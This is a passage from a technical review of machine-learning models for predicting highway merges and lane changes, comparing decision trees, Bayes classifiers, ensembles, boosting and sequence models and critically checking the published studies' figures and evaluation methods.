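misclassification rate + α × number of end nodes

When α is zero, the procedure selects the largest tree. As α rises, it keeps a branch only if each extra end node reduces the error by more than α. This gave 16 trees, each a cut-down version of the one before, with 62, 58, 53 and so on down to one end node. The error on examples outside the training set fell as the trees grew to 18 end nodes and rose beyond that, so they kept the tree with 18.

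Edara and colleagues call the examples they used to choose the tree "testing data", the term they also use for Interstate 80. Hou (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Modeling Dynamic Traffic Behavior at Bottlenecks*, a dissertation on the same experiments, calls them a "validation sample" when describing the method and "testing data" when giving the results. If the researchers chose the tree by its performance on Interstate 80, its score there is too good, though probably only slightly, since they had only 16 trees to choose from.

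The car in the opening example reaches an end node after three questions:

1. Is the lead vehicle's speed minus the merging vehicle's at least −2.7 m/s? It is +2 m/s, so yes.
2. Is the lead gap at least 7.6 metres? It is 9 metres, so yes.
3. Is the lag gap at least 2.4 metres? It is 5 metres, so yes. Merge.

MOBIL's safety criterion forbade the same merge and required a lag gap of 11.1 metres. The tree accepts less than half of that because drivers on US-101 did, in slow traffic where the lag driver could usually make room. The path also doesn't include the lag vehicle's speed, which appears in only one of the tree's 17 questions. If that vehicle were 2.4 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s, a quarter of a second from impact, the tree would still predict "merge". Such situations were presumably rare in the training data, so leaving out the speed reduced the tree's accuracy very little.

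Another path in the tree shows the effect of the ending lane. If the merging car is more than 2.7 m/s faster than the lead vehicle, the tree returns "do not merge" for lead gaps below 8.9 metres. With a longer lead gap, and once the car has covered at least 138.7 metres of the lane, it returns "merge" for any lag gap of 0.76 metres or more. Edara and colleagues attribute this to drivers becoming more aggressive as the lane runs out. That is a plausible explanation of what drivers do, but a 0.76-metre gap is too small to recommend.

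The tree's published details need checking before reuse. With 18 end nodes, the tree should have 17 thresholds, but the printed diagram has 18. The extra one, a relative speed of −10.8 with no unit, is missing from Hou's version and may be a leftover in feet per second. Eight of the end nodes contain seven or fewer training moments, so a few drivers determined their labels. Hou also redefines the distance input as the distance to the end of the lane but keeps the same thresholds. Under that definition, the path above would make drivers bolder when they had more lane left, so the original definition must be the right one.

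### Requiring both classifiers to agree

On Interstate 80, the Bayes classifier correctly classified 79.5% of non-merges and 92.3% of merges, and the decision tree 84.3% and 80.8%. The tree did about five percentage points worse there than on the 129 US-101 moments held back from training, while the Bayes classifier did about as well on both roads.

The counts for the Bayes classifier in Hou's dissertation contradict these percentages. They show 165 of 208 merges and 424 of 459 non-merges as correct, which results from applying each percentage to the wrong class. The percentages of Edara and colleagues are the correct ones, because they give the 83.5% overall accuracy in the same table, whereas the printed counts would give 88.3%.

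The researchers combined the two classifiers by majority vote, so the combination predicts a merge only if both do. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 459 non-merges and 208 merges.

| | Non-merges right | Merges right | False merges | Missed merges | Precision of "merge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 79.5% | 92.3% | 94 | 16 | 67% |
| Decision tree | 84.3% | 80.8% | 72 | 40 | 70% |
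| Both agree, cost ratio 1 | 94.3% | 79.3% | 26 | 43 | 86% |
| Both agree, cost ratio 2 | 95.4% | 73.6% | 21 | 55 | 88% |
| Both agree, cost ratio 5 | 96.7% | 49.5% | 15 | 105 | 87% |

Requiring both classifiers to agree on a merge made the biggest difference in the study. The tree predicted "merge" 240 times, and the Bayes classifier disagreed with 49 of those predictions. In 46 of the 49 cases, the driver had not merged, so requiring agreement removed almost two thirds of the tree's false merges and lost only 3 correct predictions. The classifiers learned from the same examples, but the Bayes classifier compares whole situations and the tree applies thresholds to single inputs, so they often make errors on different cases.

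The same two classifiers can also help an automated car predict whether someone will cut in, where missed merges matter more. If the car predicted a merge whenever either classifier did, it would have caught 195 of the 208 merges (94%), with 140 false alarms. Edara and colleagues did not test this rule, but the counts follow from their results.

All these scores apply to the second in which the car begins to drift towards the target lane, so the prediction horizon is almost zero. Wang (2017), in *Prediction of Mandatory Lane Changing Behavior Using Artificial Neural Network Model*, criticises some existing models for recognising a lane change only after it has happened. To predict NGSIM merges earlier, Wang trained a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. It correctly predicted 89.6% of merges and 92.2% of non-merges one second ahead, but 78.8% and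 81.1% at 1.8 seconds ahead. Both figures fell by about 11 points in 0.8 seconds, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from seeing the situation just before the driver acts.

### What a higher cost ratio buys

Raising the cost ratio makes the system recommend fewer merges, but the recommendations are no more reliable. Edara and colleagues present the ratio as a way to make the system safer, since non-merge accuracy rises with it. The system recommends merging 191 times at a ratio of 1 and 118 times at a ratio of 5, and in both cases about one in eight of those recommendations is for a moment when the driver did not merge. The precision values in the table, 86%, 87% and 88%, differ too little to mean anything with so few cases.

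The higher ratio leads to fewer false merges, 15 instead of 26, and each false merge could cause a collision. But each time a vehicle refuses a gap, it has less lane left in which to merge, a familiar problem for heavy vehicles at work zones. Enan and colleagues (2025), who predict conflicts for large trucks approaching a closed lane, say that trucks using older methods commonly stop at the end of the lane, while trucks using their method can merge earlier without stopping.

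The claim can be tested by adding up the weighted errors. The table below counts each missed merge as 1 and each false merge as 1, 2 or 5.

| Classifier set to a cost ratio of | Total cost if a false merge counts 1 | If it counts 2 | If it counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 95 | 173 |
| 2 | 76 | 97 | 160 |
| 5 | 120 | 135 | 180 |

If the method worked as intended, each setting would have the lowest total in its own column, but only the setting of 1 does. An engineer who believed that a false merge was five times as bad as a missed one would do better with the classifier set to 2 than with the one set to 5. Going from 2 to 5 removes 6 false merges, equivalent to 30 missed ones, but adds 50 missed merges. Even the classifier set to 1 would do slightly better than the one set to 5.

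One cause is that the cost ratio enters only the Bayes classifier, whose probabilities are rough. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards to its probability estimates. Edara and colleagues do this, but the results depend on how accurate the estimates are. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves that, with plenty of data, moving the decision threshold after training is the best solution if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it cannot, the best model depends on the cost ratio, and an engineer should include the costs in the training.

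*Modeling Highway Lane Changing Using Bayesian Networks*, another study of US-101, had similarly disappointing results. It compares a rule that minimises errors with one that minimises their cost. The error-minimising rule correctly classified 73.35% of the moments without a lane change and 84.10% of lane changes, while the cost-minimising rule correctly classified only 66.00% and 79.92%. Moving a threshold on one set of probabilities cannot lower accuracy on both classes, so the two rules must have differed in something besides the threshold.

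Elkan also shows how to correct probabilities when one class is more common in training than in use. Merges made up 46% of the training moments but only 31% of those on Interstate 80. If nothing else about the roads differed, the classifier would overstate the odds of a merge there by a factor of about 1.9. The 71% in the worked example would become 57%, which is no longer enough at a cost ratio of 2. This overstatement would make the classifier predict merges too readily, so it cannot explain why the setting of 5 was too cautious. The meaning of a cost ratio also depends on the sampling interval. Sampling every half second would give about twice as many non-merges around each situation and halve the estimated odds of a merge, so a cost ratio of 1 would act like a ratio of 2 in the original study.

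The tree could have used the cost ratio too. Elkan advises estimating a probability from the mix of examples at each end node. At a cost ratio of 5, an end node should return "merge" only if merges make up at least 83% of its examples. Three of the tree's eight "merge" end nodes fall short, including one with 77 moments, of which 80.5% were merges. Relabelling those three would raise the tree's precision on its training data from 86% to 90% and reduce its total cost at that ratio from 214 to 193. The gain would probably be smaller on new data, particularly because some end nodes contain so few examples. The usual remedy for small end nodes is to add one imaginary example of each class, so that five merges out of five become six out of seven, or 86%.

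The cost ratio also need not be the same everywhere on the lane. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case, as when the loss from a fraudulent payment depends on its size. A missed merge is more serious as the lane runs out, so a designer could start with a cost ratio of 5 and lower it to 2 towards the end. The classifier would then reject the situation with odds of 2.49 early on the lane and accept it near the end. This reproduces the growing urgency of human drivers, along with its danger, so a sensible design would also enforce a minimum gap whatever the ratio.

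### An unfair baseline

Edara and colleagues compared their classifiers with a logit model, the conventional method, and concluded that the classifiers were far better. The logit model was right for 95.7% of merges but only 20.9% of non-merges. Its overall accuracy was 44.2%, well below the 68.8% from never recommending a merge.

The printed coefficients raise doubts about the comparison. For the probability of a merge, they give

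V = 1.967 + 0.163 × (relative lead speed) + 0.070 × (relative lag speed) + 0.061 × (lead gap) + 0.003 × (lag gap) − 0.004 × (distance along the lane)

When the speeds are equal, the gaps are 10 metres and the car has 100 metres of lane behind it, V is 2.21 and the probability of a merge is 90%. With no gap, the probability is still 83%. If the inputs are in feet, the two probabilities are 94% and 66%. A model like this predicts a merge in almost every situation, and on Interstate 80 it did so at 562 of the 667 moments.

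A logit model fitted in the usual way, with a constant term, cannot behave like this on its own training data, because its average predicted probability must equal the share of merges in those data, which was 46%. In metres, the printed coefficients could produce that average only if merging cars were typically about 10 m/s faster than the traffic beside them. Either the coefficients contain an error or the inputs for the two roads were in different units. Edara and colleagues report the model's score only on Interstate 80, but its score on US-101 would have shown either problem.

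The sign of the last coefficient is also suspicious. Every 100 metres along the lane reduces the odds of a merge by a third, although in the tree merging is easier near the end. Measuring distance to the end of the lane instead, as Hou does, would make the sign plausible, but the tree would then make merging harder near the end.

The study therefore does not show that the classifiers outperform a properly fitted logit model. A fair test would refit the logit model in consistent units, choose its threshold on the held-back US-101 data and then test it once on the Interstate 80 data. It would also allow for nonlinear effects. The lag gap has no significant effect in the logit model (p = 0.47), yet four of the decision tree's splits use it. A driver cares greatly whether the lag gap is 1 metre or 5 but hardly at all whether it is 40 or 44, and a single linear coefficient cannot represent both.

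The other comparison, a fuzzy system with 120 rules, correctly predicted 73.6% of non-merges and 71.6% of merges. It is a more credible baseline, and both classifiers beat it. Hou's dissertation adds random forest and AdaBoost, two methods that combine many trees, which reached overall accuracies of 88.3% and 88.9% on the same test.

### Trees for work zones

Meng and Weng (2012), in *Classification and Regression Tree Approach for Predicting Drivers' Merging Behavior*, had already used a tree to predict merges where roadworks close a lane. They recorded merges at a short-term work zone in Singapore and grew the tree from eight factors. It had seven levels and 15 end nodes, about the size of the US-101 tree, and predicted merges much more accurately than a binary logit model. They also argue that a tree lets traffic engineers easily follow how drivers reach their decisions. This is a real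 advantage, because a path of three or four questions can reveal an unsafe rule that isn't visible in an accuracy figure.

Part of the trees' lead over logit models may come from researchers choosing simple logit models for the comparison. A standard logit model gives a factor such as speed a single fixed coefficient, but the factor's influence can change from one second to the next during a merge. In *Time-Dependent Drivers' Merging Behavior Model in Work Zone Merging Areas*, Weng, Li and Yu let the effects vary over the course of the manoeuvre, and their model predicted work-zone merges better than a standard logistic model.

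Weng, Xue and Yan (2016), in *Modeling Vehicle Merging Behavior in Work Zone Merging Areas*, included times to collision among the inputs to their decision tree, which Edara and colleagues did not. They modelled the period from the start of a merge to its completion. Drivers tended to finish early if they were travelling fast, had little distance left before the work zone, or had a short time to collision with the vehicle ahead in their own lane. The tree with times to collision predicted better than one without them.

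It has one alarming rule, that drivers tended to carry on merging when the times to collision with vehicles in the through lane became very small. This may be reasonable for a driver already halfway across, since turning back could be no safer. Weng, Xue and Yan consider their rules ready for a merging assistance system, but without a separate limit on the time to collision, such a system would advise drivers to continue when a crash was closest. Each driver who had carried on in the recordings would count as evidence that the advice was correct.

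## Ensembles, boosted trees and sequence models

Requiring a decision tree and a Bayes classifier to agree removed almost two thirds of the tree's false merge predictions on Interstate 80. An ensemble extends this idea by combining the votes of a hundred or more classifiers, usually decision trees. Voting helps only if the members make different mistakes, so most of the work in designing an ensemble goes into making the trees differ.

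### Random forests

A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, and averaging many trees evens out such accidents. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. With a correlation of 0.5, 150 trees have about half the variance of one tree, and another thousand would barely reduce it further. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would reduce the variance to about 0.3σ².

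A random forest lowers the correlation between trees in two ways. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the training moments, drawn with replacement, so some moments appear several times and about 37% not at all. At each question, the program also chooses from only a few randomly picked inputs, which keeps a dominant input such as the lead vehicle's relative speed from coming first in every tree. The program tests each tree on the moments missing from its sample, so it can estimate the forest's error as the forest grows. Hou grew 150 trees on the five inputs of the earlier US-101 study, with three candidate inputs at each question, and the estimated error stopped improving after about 100 trees.

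### AdaBoost, one round at a time

The trees in a random forest do not depend on each other, so a program can grow them in any order. Boosting grows trees in sequence, and each new tree concentrates on the moments that earlier trees got wrong. AdaBoost, the classic version, does this by giving every training moment a weight.

Suppose there are ten moments, each with a weight of 0.1, and the first tree misclassifies two of them. One round then goes as follows:

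1. The tree's error ε is the total weight of its mistakes, 0.2.
2. The program computes β = ε/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
3. It multiplies the weights of the eight correct moments by β, which reduces each from 0.1 to 0.025. The two mistakes keep their weight of 0.1.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each correct moment now has 0.0625 and each mistake 0.25.

The two mistakes now carry half of the total weight, and the eight correct moments carry the other half. A second tree that repeated the first one's answers would have a weighted error of 50%, no better than a coin toss, so its answers have to differ from the first tree's. In the final vote, each tree's vote has a weight of ln(1/β). The first tree's weight is 1.39, and later trees with errors of 30% and 40% would have weights of 0.85 and 0.41, so the first could outvote the other two together.

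AdaBoost's reweighting is a weakness with merging data, because some drivers may have refused ample gaps. Trees that fit typical behaviour will misclassify such a refusal round after round, and the weight on that case will keep rising until some tree learns a rule to fit it. Hou names sensitivity to noisy data and outliers as AdaBoost's main limitation.

The table sets Hou's two ensembles, from 2014, beside the earlier classifiers on the 667 test moments from Interstate 80.

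| | False merges | Missed merges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 72 | 40 | 83.2% |
| Random forest | 56 | 22 | 88.3% |
| AdaBoost | 52 | 22 | 88.9% |
| Tree and Bayes classifier agree | 26 | 43 | 89.7% |

Both ensembles clearly beat the single tree, and the difference of four moments between them is too small to be meaningful. The older combination of two classifiers, which Hou's comparison does not include, was slightly more accurate than either ensemble. It predicted half as many false merges but missed twice as many real ones. It is therefore better for advising a driver, while AdaBoost is better for predicting that another car will cut in. If a missed merge counts five times as much as a false one, AdaBoost's weighted error total is 162, against 241 for the combination and 174 for the Bayes classifier alone.

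### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting, which the XGBoost and LightGBM libraries use, replaces the weights with a running score for each moment. Each tree adds a number to the score, and the logit formula turns the score into a probability. The next tree is trained to reduce the remaining errors.

For each moment, the program computes g, the predicted probability of a merge minus 1 if the driver merged or minus 0 if not. It also computes h = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. G and H are the sums of g and h over a group of moments. The value of a question that divides a group into a left and a right part is

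gain = ½ · [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

Here γ is a penalty for each extra end node, which discourages large trees, and λ pulls the output of small end nodes towards zero. The invented group from the discussion of entropy had 50 merges and 50 non-merges. Splitting it by lead gap put 45 merges and 15 non-merges on one side and 5 merges and 35 non-merges on the other. If every moment starts at a probability of 50%, G is −15 on the first side and +15 on the second, and H is 15 and 10. With λ = 1, the gain is 17.3 − γ. Each end node then outputs −G/(H + λ), which is 0.94 on the first side and −1.36 on the second. These scores give merge probabilities of 72% and 20%, close to the actual shares of 75% and 12.5%. The program adds only a fraction of each output, which leaves room for later trees to make corrections.

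LightGBM speeds up the search for splits by sorting each input's values into bins and testing only the boundaries between them. It also splits whichever end node offers the largest gain, at any depth in the tree. In *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, XGBoost was at most 0.4 percentage points more accurate than LightGBM but took about six times as long to train on ramp data.

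### Combining different kinds of classifier

An ensemble can combine models other than trees. Khelfa and colleagues fitted six kinds of classifier, including a logistic regression, a decision tree and a small neural network, to highD recordings of two-lane carriageways and compared them with the rule-based model MOBIL. All the lane changes were discretionary, with drivers either moving left to overtake or moving back to the right. The models used the distances and relative speeds of four neighbouring vehicles to predict each lane change two seconds before the car crossed the line.

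For cars in the right lane, the neural network had an error of 5.1% and MOBIL 9.9%, while always predicting "stay" would have given about 14.5%. The errors on lane changes were much larger, with the network missing 22.8% of the overtaking manoeuvres and MOBIL 54.5%. The researchers had fitted MOBIL's parameters to the same recordings, so it was not at a disadvantage in data. However, the fit gave drivers a desired speed of about 63 m/s (227 km/h) in traffic where cars averaged 116 km/h. This implausible value suggests that MOBIL's formula does not describe these decisions well. The comparison does not apply to drivers at the end of a ramp.

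The researchers combined the six classifiers in ten ways. Some were simple votes, and others used stacking, in which another classifier receives the six predictions and the original inputs and learns how to combine the predictions. The best combinations had errors of about 5% in the right lane and 4% in the left, no better than the neural network alone. The six classifiers' errors had an average correlation of about 0.64. By the variance formula for random forests, averaging six classifiers with that correlation removes only 30% of the variance, whereas averaging six independent ones would remove 83%. Classifiers that all receive the same eight inputs tend to fail on the same drivers, those whose reasons are not captured by the inputs.

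With 24 inputs, including the car's sideways speed and acceleration, prediction at two seconds was almost perfect because the car had already begun to drift. At four seconds, the best stacked model's total error was still only 2%, but it missed 12.2% of overtaking manoeuvres and 20.5% of returns to the right. In the right lane, some models did better at four seconds than at three, probably by chance, since having less information is unlikely to improve prediction and the data contained only 371 overtaking cars.

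### Adding a game to the training

Learned models need many examples, but recorded merges are scarce. In *An evolutionary game theory-based machine learning framework*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to compensate by adding a model of how drivers interact. They studied mandatory lane changes using 586 samples from the auxiliary lane and the adjacent lane on US-101.

Their game has the same players and choices as the merging game described earlier. Instead of solving for an equilibrium directly, the model starts with a probability for each choice and adjusts it step by step. If x is the probability that the merging driver changes lane, then

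dx/dt = x · (payoff of changing − average payoff)

An option with an above-average payoff becomes more likely until the probabilities settle. The researchers divided drivers into aggressive and conservative ones and fitted separate payoffs to each pairing. The game returns "merge" if merging and yielding each end up with a probability above 50% and the times to collision with the lead and lag vehicles both exceed 6.25 seconds. In the opening example, the lag vehicle's time to collision is five seconds, so the game would keep the car in its lane.

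The learned classifier trains on both the drivers' actual decisions and the game's predictions. With LightGBM as the learner, the hybrid matched 86.5% of the drivers' decisions, with a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 94.4%. It was more accurate than LightGBM alone at every size of training set, though its lead shrank as the set grew. It also predicted more realistically where along the lane drivers merge, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) 15–19% lower than for LightGBM alone.

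One would expect that pattern if the game supplied useful knowledge, but its payoffs are odd because they make drivers more timid as the lane runs out, whereas real drivers become bolder. For two aggressive drivers, merging is worth 0.98 × (time to collision) + 0.02 × (distance to the end of the lane) if the lag driver yields, and −0.98 × (time to collision) if not. Waiting is worth −0.02 × (distance to the end of the lane), so it has its lowest payoff when plenty of lane is left. With a time to collision of five seconds, merging has the higher expected payoff at the start of a 200-metre lane if the lag driver yields with a probability of 7%, but with 60 metres left the probability must be 34%.

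Xu and colleagues got the best results when training gave the game's predictions a weight of 0.1 and drivers' actual decisions a weight of 0.9. They chose the weights using the test data, so the hybrid's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. With so little weight, the game may help mainly by reducing overfitting, and a better game might help more.

### Models that take in a sequence

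The classifiers described so far use a snapshot or a few statistics of the recent past. Sequence models process the last few seconds frame by frame, so they can detect when a lag driver slows down to make room.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a list of numbers, its memory, and updates it at every frame:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current frame and its own previous output. Suppose one number in the memory tracks how much the lag driver has slowed down and stands at 0.80. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate value of 0.2, the number becomes 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82. A forget gate near 1 lets the network retain information about an event from several seconds ago. An output gate determines how much of the memory affects the current prediction.

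A transformer compares every frame with every other instead of keeping a running memory. It gives each pair a relevance score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the logit formula. Each frame then becomes a weighted average of all the frames, so an event four seconds ago can influence the result as directly as the latest one. The comparison ignores order, so the designer has to add the time of each frame to the input.

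*Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) sets up a typical task for both and for a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence. The input is the recent paths of one vehicle and up to eight around it, and the three classes are left change, right change and no change.

### Straight roads and ramps

*Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* uses the same three classes and compares LightGBM with an LSTM on the straight roads of highD and the ramps of exiD. A lane change begins when the vehicle is at least 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane and then drifts in one direction for at least half a second. The researchers trained the models on some recording sites and tested them on others.

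The study calls its approach physics-informed in two senses. The first is its choice of inputs, 99 for highD and 104 for exiD, which include speeds, the position within the lane, time to collision and, on exiD, the distance to the ramp's entry or exit. Some of the inputs have less physical meaning than their names suggest. A gap counts as "safe" only if it is more than two standard deviations above the average gap at a lane change. In highD the averages are 55 to 84 metres and the standard deviations 48 to 68, so the limit is over 150 metres, and drivers often change lane into much smaller gaps. Another input, "closing gap time", is the distance divided by the size of the speed difference, whatever its direction. In the opening example, it is 4.5 seconds for the lead vehicle and 5 seconds for the lag vehicle, which makes the lead vehicle the more urgent danger by this measure, although it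 is pulling away. The inputs also include the speed differences, so LightGBM can still distinguish closing gaps from widening ones.

The other physical element is a set of monotonic constraints, which prevent the predicted probability of a lane change from falling as certain inputs, such as the number of safe gaps, increase. While growing a tree, the program rejects any split that would violate a constraint. Such a constraint could have excluded the alarming rule in the work-zone tree, which predicted that drivers would still merge when the time to collision became very small. The constraints fix only the direction of an effect, and the gap size at which the prediction changes is still learned from the drivers' data.

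One of the researchers' constraints works poorly on ramps. It requires the probability to rise with "lane advantage", which measures how much more room the neighbouring lane offers than the current one. A car alone on an auxiliary lane has nothing ahead of it except the end of the lane, so its lane advantage is strongly negative, but it still has to merge.

LightGBM beat the LSTM on every test. The table gives the scores in per cent.

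| | Seconds ahead | Accuracy, straight road | Accuracy, ramps | Macro F1, straight road | Macro F1, ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| | 2 | 99.5 | 89.5 | 91.3 | 83.4 |
| | 3 | 99.1 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| LSTM | 1 | 99.7 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 77.0 |
| | 2 | 99.3 | 77.4 | 88.5 | 72.3 |
| | 3 | 98.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 68.8 |

The study's abstract gives LightGBM a macro F1 of 88.7% for predictions one second ahead at ramps, but the F1 scores for the three classes average 90.0%. The rarity of lane changes explains much of the near-perfect accuracy on straight roads, where always predicting "no change" one second ahead would be right about 99% of the time.

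The LSTM did worse than LightGBM, but this doesn't show that trees are better than sequence models in general. The LSTM was small, with only two layers, and LightGBM received hand-made summaries of the recent past, such as the average and spread of the speed over one second. A larger network might learn better summaries with enough data, but lane changes are rare, and a model given hand-made summaries doesn't have to learn its own.

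### Why ramps are harder

Part of the difference between ramps and straight roads comes from the choice of metric. When predicting three seconds ahead, LightGBM's accuracy is 17.9 points lower at ramps than on straight roads, but its macro F1 is only 9.4 points lower. The rest of the difference seems to arise because prediction is harder at ramps, for which there are at least three explanations.

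The most obvious explanation is timing. On a straight road, a model mostly has to identify the few drivers who want to leave their lane. On an auxiliary lane nearly everyone wants to, so the model has to predict whether they will do so in the next three seconds, which depends on when a gap arrives and what the lag driver does. LightGBM's results support this explanation, since it did best with one second of history on straight roads and six seconds at ramps.

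A second explanation is that the models were trained at four interchanges and tested at three others. Straight stretches of motorway are much alike, but interchanges differ in the length of their lanes and the layout of their exits. Training and testing at the same interchange on different days would show how much this matters, but the study did not do this.

Third, exiD's lane changes include merges from ramps, moves towards exits and ordinary overtaking on the main carriageway. Since German ramps normally join from the right, most merges are left changes, and the F1 score for left changes at ramps fell from 85.1% at one second to 70.3% at three. But overtaking drivers also move left, so none of the scores here measures mandatory merges alone.

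Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, tested the timing explanation, in effect, by giving LightGBM inputs that describe change. These record whether a time to collision is falling, how long a gap is likely to last, and whether the driver has drifted and then turned back. The most useful was the "feasibility margin":

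feasibility margin = time the gap will last − time needed to complete the lane change

In the opening example, the lag gap is 5 metres and shrinks by 1 metre a second. If the smallest usable lag gap is 2 metres, this one will last three seconds. A lane change that takes four seconds has a margin of −1 second, so the gap will become too small before the car is across. The definition has to use the lag gap because the whole space between the lead and lag vehicles is growing by 1 metre a second and would never seem too small.

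Shi and colleagues also built a fusion model, in which an LSTM summarises the raw sequence and LightGBM takes that summary and the new inputs. The table shows macro F1 at ramps, in per cent.

| | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 85.3 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| LightGBM, original inputs | 90.0 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| LightGBM, inputs describing change | 92.0 | 87.9 | 82.1 |
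| LSTM and LightGBM combined | 93.9 | 90.7 | 85.3 |

The new inputs improved LightGBM's macro F1 by 1.9 to 4.5 points at ramps but by less than 0.7 points on straight roads, which fits the idea that ramps are hard because the situation keeps changing. When predicting three seconds ahead, the fusion model was 87.6% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the earlier LightGBM. Leaving out the feasibility inputs lowered macro F1 by 2.7 points, more than leaving out any other group of inputs.

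The comparison with sequence models is weaker than it looks, because the paper's bidirectional LSTM is probably the earlier study's two-layer LSTM under another name. Their scores match to four decimal places on every test, although the paper lists its model as trained on raw trajectories and the earlier one received the hand-made inputs. The transformer is a separate baseline. Its scores drop sharply between one and two seconds, which suggests that it relied mostly on the start of the drift.

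The fusion model's final decision rule treats a missed lane change as worse than a false alarm. This suits a car predicting other vehicles' lane changes, but not one deciding whether to merge.

### Categories, causes and language models

Several recent predictors are designed to explain their predictions as well as make them accurately. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, describe one that combines a knowledge graph with Bayesian inference, and use it to drive a simulated car. Its 12 inputs include sideways speed, the distance to the lane marking and five time-to-collision values. The program first converts each number to a category, so that a short time to collision becomes "critical". It then stores the results as triples, such as (vehicle, time to collision, critical), which make up the knowledge graph.

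A method called TransE then gives every vehicle, category and relation a vector of 100 numbers. It adjusts the vectors until, for each true triple, the sum of the first two vectors is close to the third. Similar situations end up with similar vectors, so the system can judge combinations of categories that did not occur in training. The system uses Bayesian inference with these vectors to estimate the probabilities of a left change, a right change and staying in lane, given the observed categories.

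Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* that the original 2024 version had F1 scores on highD of 98.0% two seconds before the vehicle crosses the lane marking, 93.6% at three seconds and 66.5% at four. Shi and colleagues instead count back from the start of the drift. Khelfa and colleagues found that sideways movement is visible up to two seconds before the crossing, so a prediction made three seconds before the crossing may come only one second before the drift. The two groups' scores are therefore not comparable, even at the same nominal horizon.

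The second 2026 paper replaces the flat list of categories with a graph of causes. In the graph, speeds affect relative speed, relative speed and the gap affect the time to collision, and the time to collision affects the manoeuvre. Experts ruled out impossible arrows, such as one from the manoeuvre back to the traffic, and the program learned the rest. When the researchers changed the time to collision with the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" in the model, the probability of a lane change rose by 0.45, while a randomly generated stand-in variable had almost no effect. Manzour and colleagues do not claim that the graph shows the real causes of drivers' decisions. The model's macro F1 was 95.4% or higher in each of the last three seconds before the crossing and 80.9% between four and five seconds before it.

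A causal graph learned from highD can link a lane change to a slow lorry but not to a lane that ends in 60 metres, because highD contains no ramps. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which updates the probability of each manoeuvre as new observations arrive, also relies on highD. The strongest recent results for straight roads therefore do not show how well these methods work at ramps, where LightGBM lost 18 points of accuracy at three seconds.

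*LC-LLM* (2024) fine-tunes a large language model to predict lane changes. The prompt describes the traffic scene in ordinary sentences, including the speeds and positions of the vehicles, and the model continues the text with the predicted manoeuvre and path. The prompt also asks for the reasoning behind the prediction. In the comparison by Manzour and colleagues, the model's F1 scores on highD were 98.5% in the last second before the crossing and 98.9% in the second before that, about the same as those of much smaller models. They point out that its explanations come from the prompt and the model's knowledge of language, without any test of whether a stated reason affected the answer. If the model predicts that a car will merge "because the gap is large", an engineer could test this by shrinking the gap in the prompt and seeing whether the prediction changes.

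## Checking what an accuracy figure means

The models in the previous sections score from about 65% to over 99%, but these scores alone can't be used to rank them, because the studies differ in what they count as a lane change, which moments they test and how many of those moments are lane changes. An evaluator can check these points in the order in which researchers build a study, starting with the label and the recordings, then the split between training and test data and the mix of classes. The evaluator can then check the finished model, such as how it performs on other roads or with worse sensors. Many of these checks need only arithmetic on figures published in the study.

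### What a non-merge records

Edara and colleagues label an observation "non-merge" if the driver had not begun to drift towards the target lane in that second. The driver may have judged the gap too small, or may have been about to take it. On Interstate 80, each of the 208 merging drivers could have supplied one non-merge from the second just before the merge, so up to 45% of the 459 non-merges may come from drivers who were about to merge. Edara and colleagues treat a false merge as a possible crash, but a classifier that returns "merge" in that second is one second early, probably for the same gap. Both this error and returning "merge" when the lag vehicle would hit the car lower the 94.3% accuracy on non-merges by the same amount, although the second error is much worse.

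An evaluator can check how dangerous the 26 false merges were by calculating, for each one, how hard the lag driver would have had to brake if the car had moved over. If gentle braking would have been enough in nearly every case, 94.3% understates the classifier's performance. If three or four would have ended in a collision, the classifier is unfit to advise drivers, whatever its percentage. This calculation needs a car-following model because nobody merged at those moments. For the 165 merges on which classifier and driver agreed, the trajectory data include the lag vehicle's actual braking. Edara and colleagues report neither set of braking figures.

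### When the lane change begins

A one-second prediction horizon means little unless you know which moment counts as the lane change. The table applies four studies' definitions to a hypothetical car, 1.8 metres wide, that moves sideways from the centre of a 3.6-metre lane at a steady 0.9 m/s.

| Moment that counts as the lane change | Used by | Time after the drift starts | The car one second earlier |
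|---|---|---|---|
| Car starts to drift | Edara and colleagues | 0 s | Not yet drifting |
| Car is 0.2 m off centre and still drifting | *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* | 0.2 s | Not yet drifting |
| Car's edge reaches the lane marking | Manzour and colleagues | 1.0 s | Starting to drift |
| Car's centre crosses the lane marking | *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* | 2.0 s | 0.9 m off centre, with its edge at the marking |

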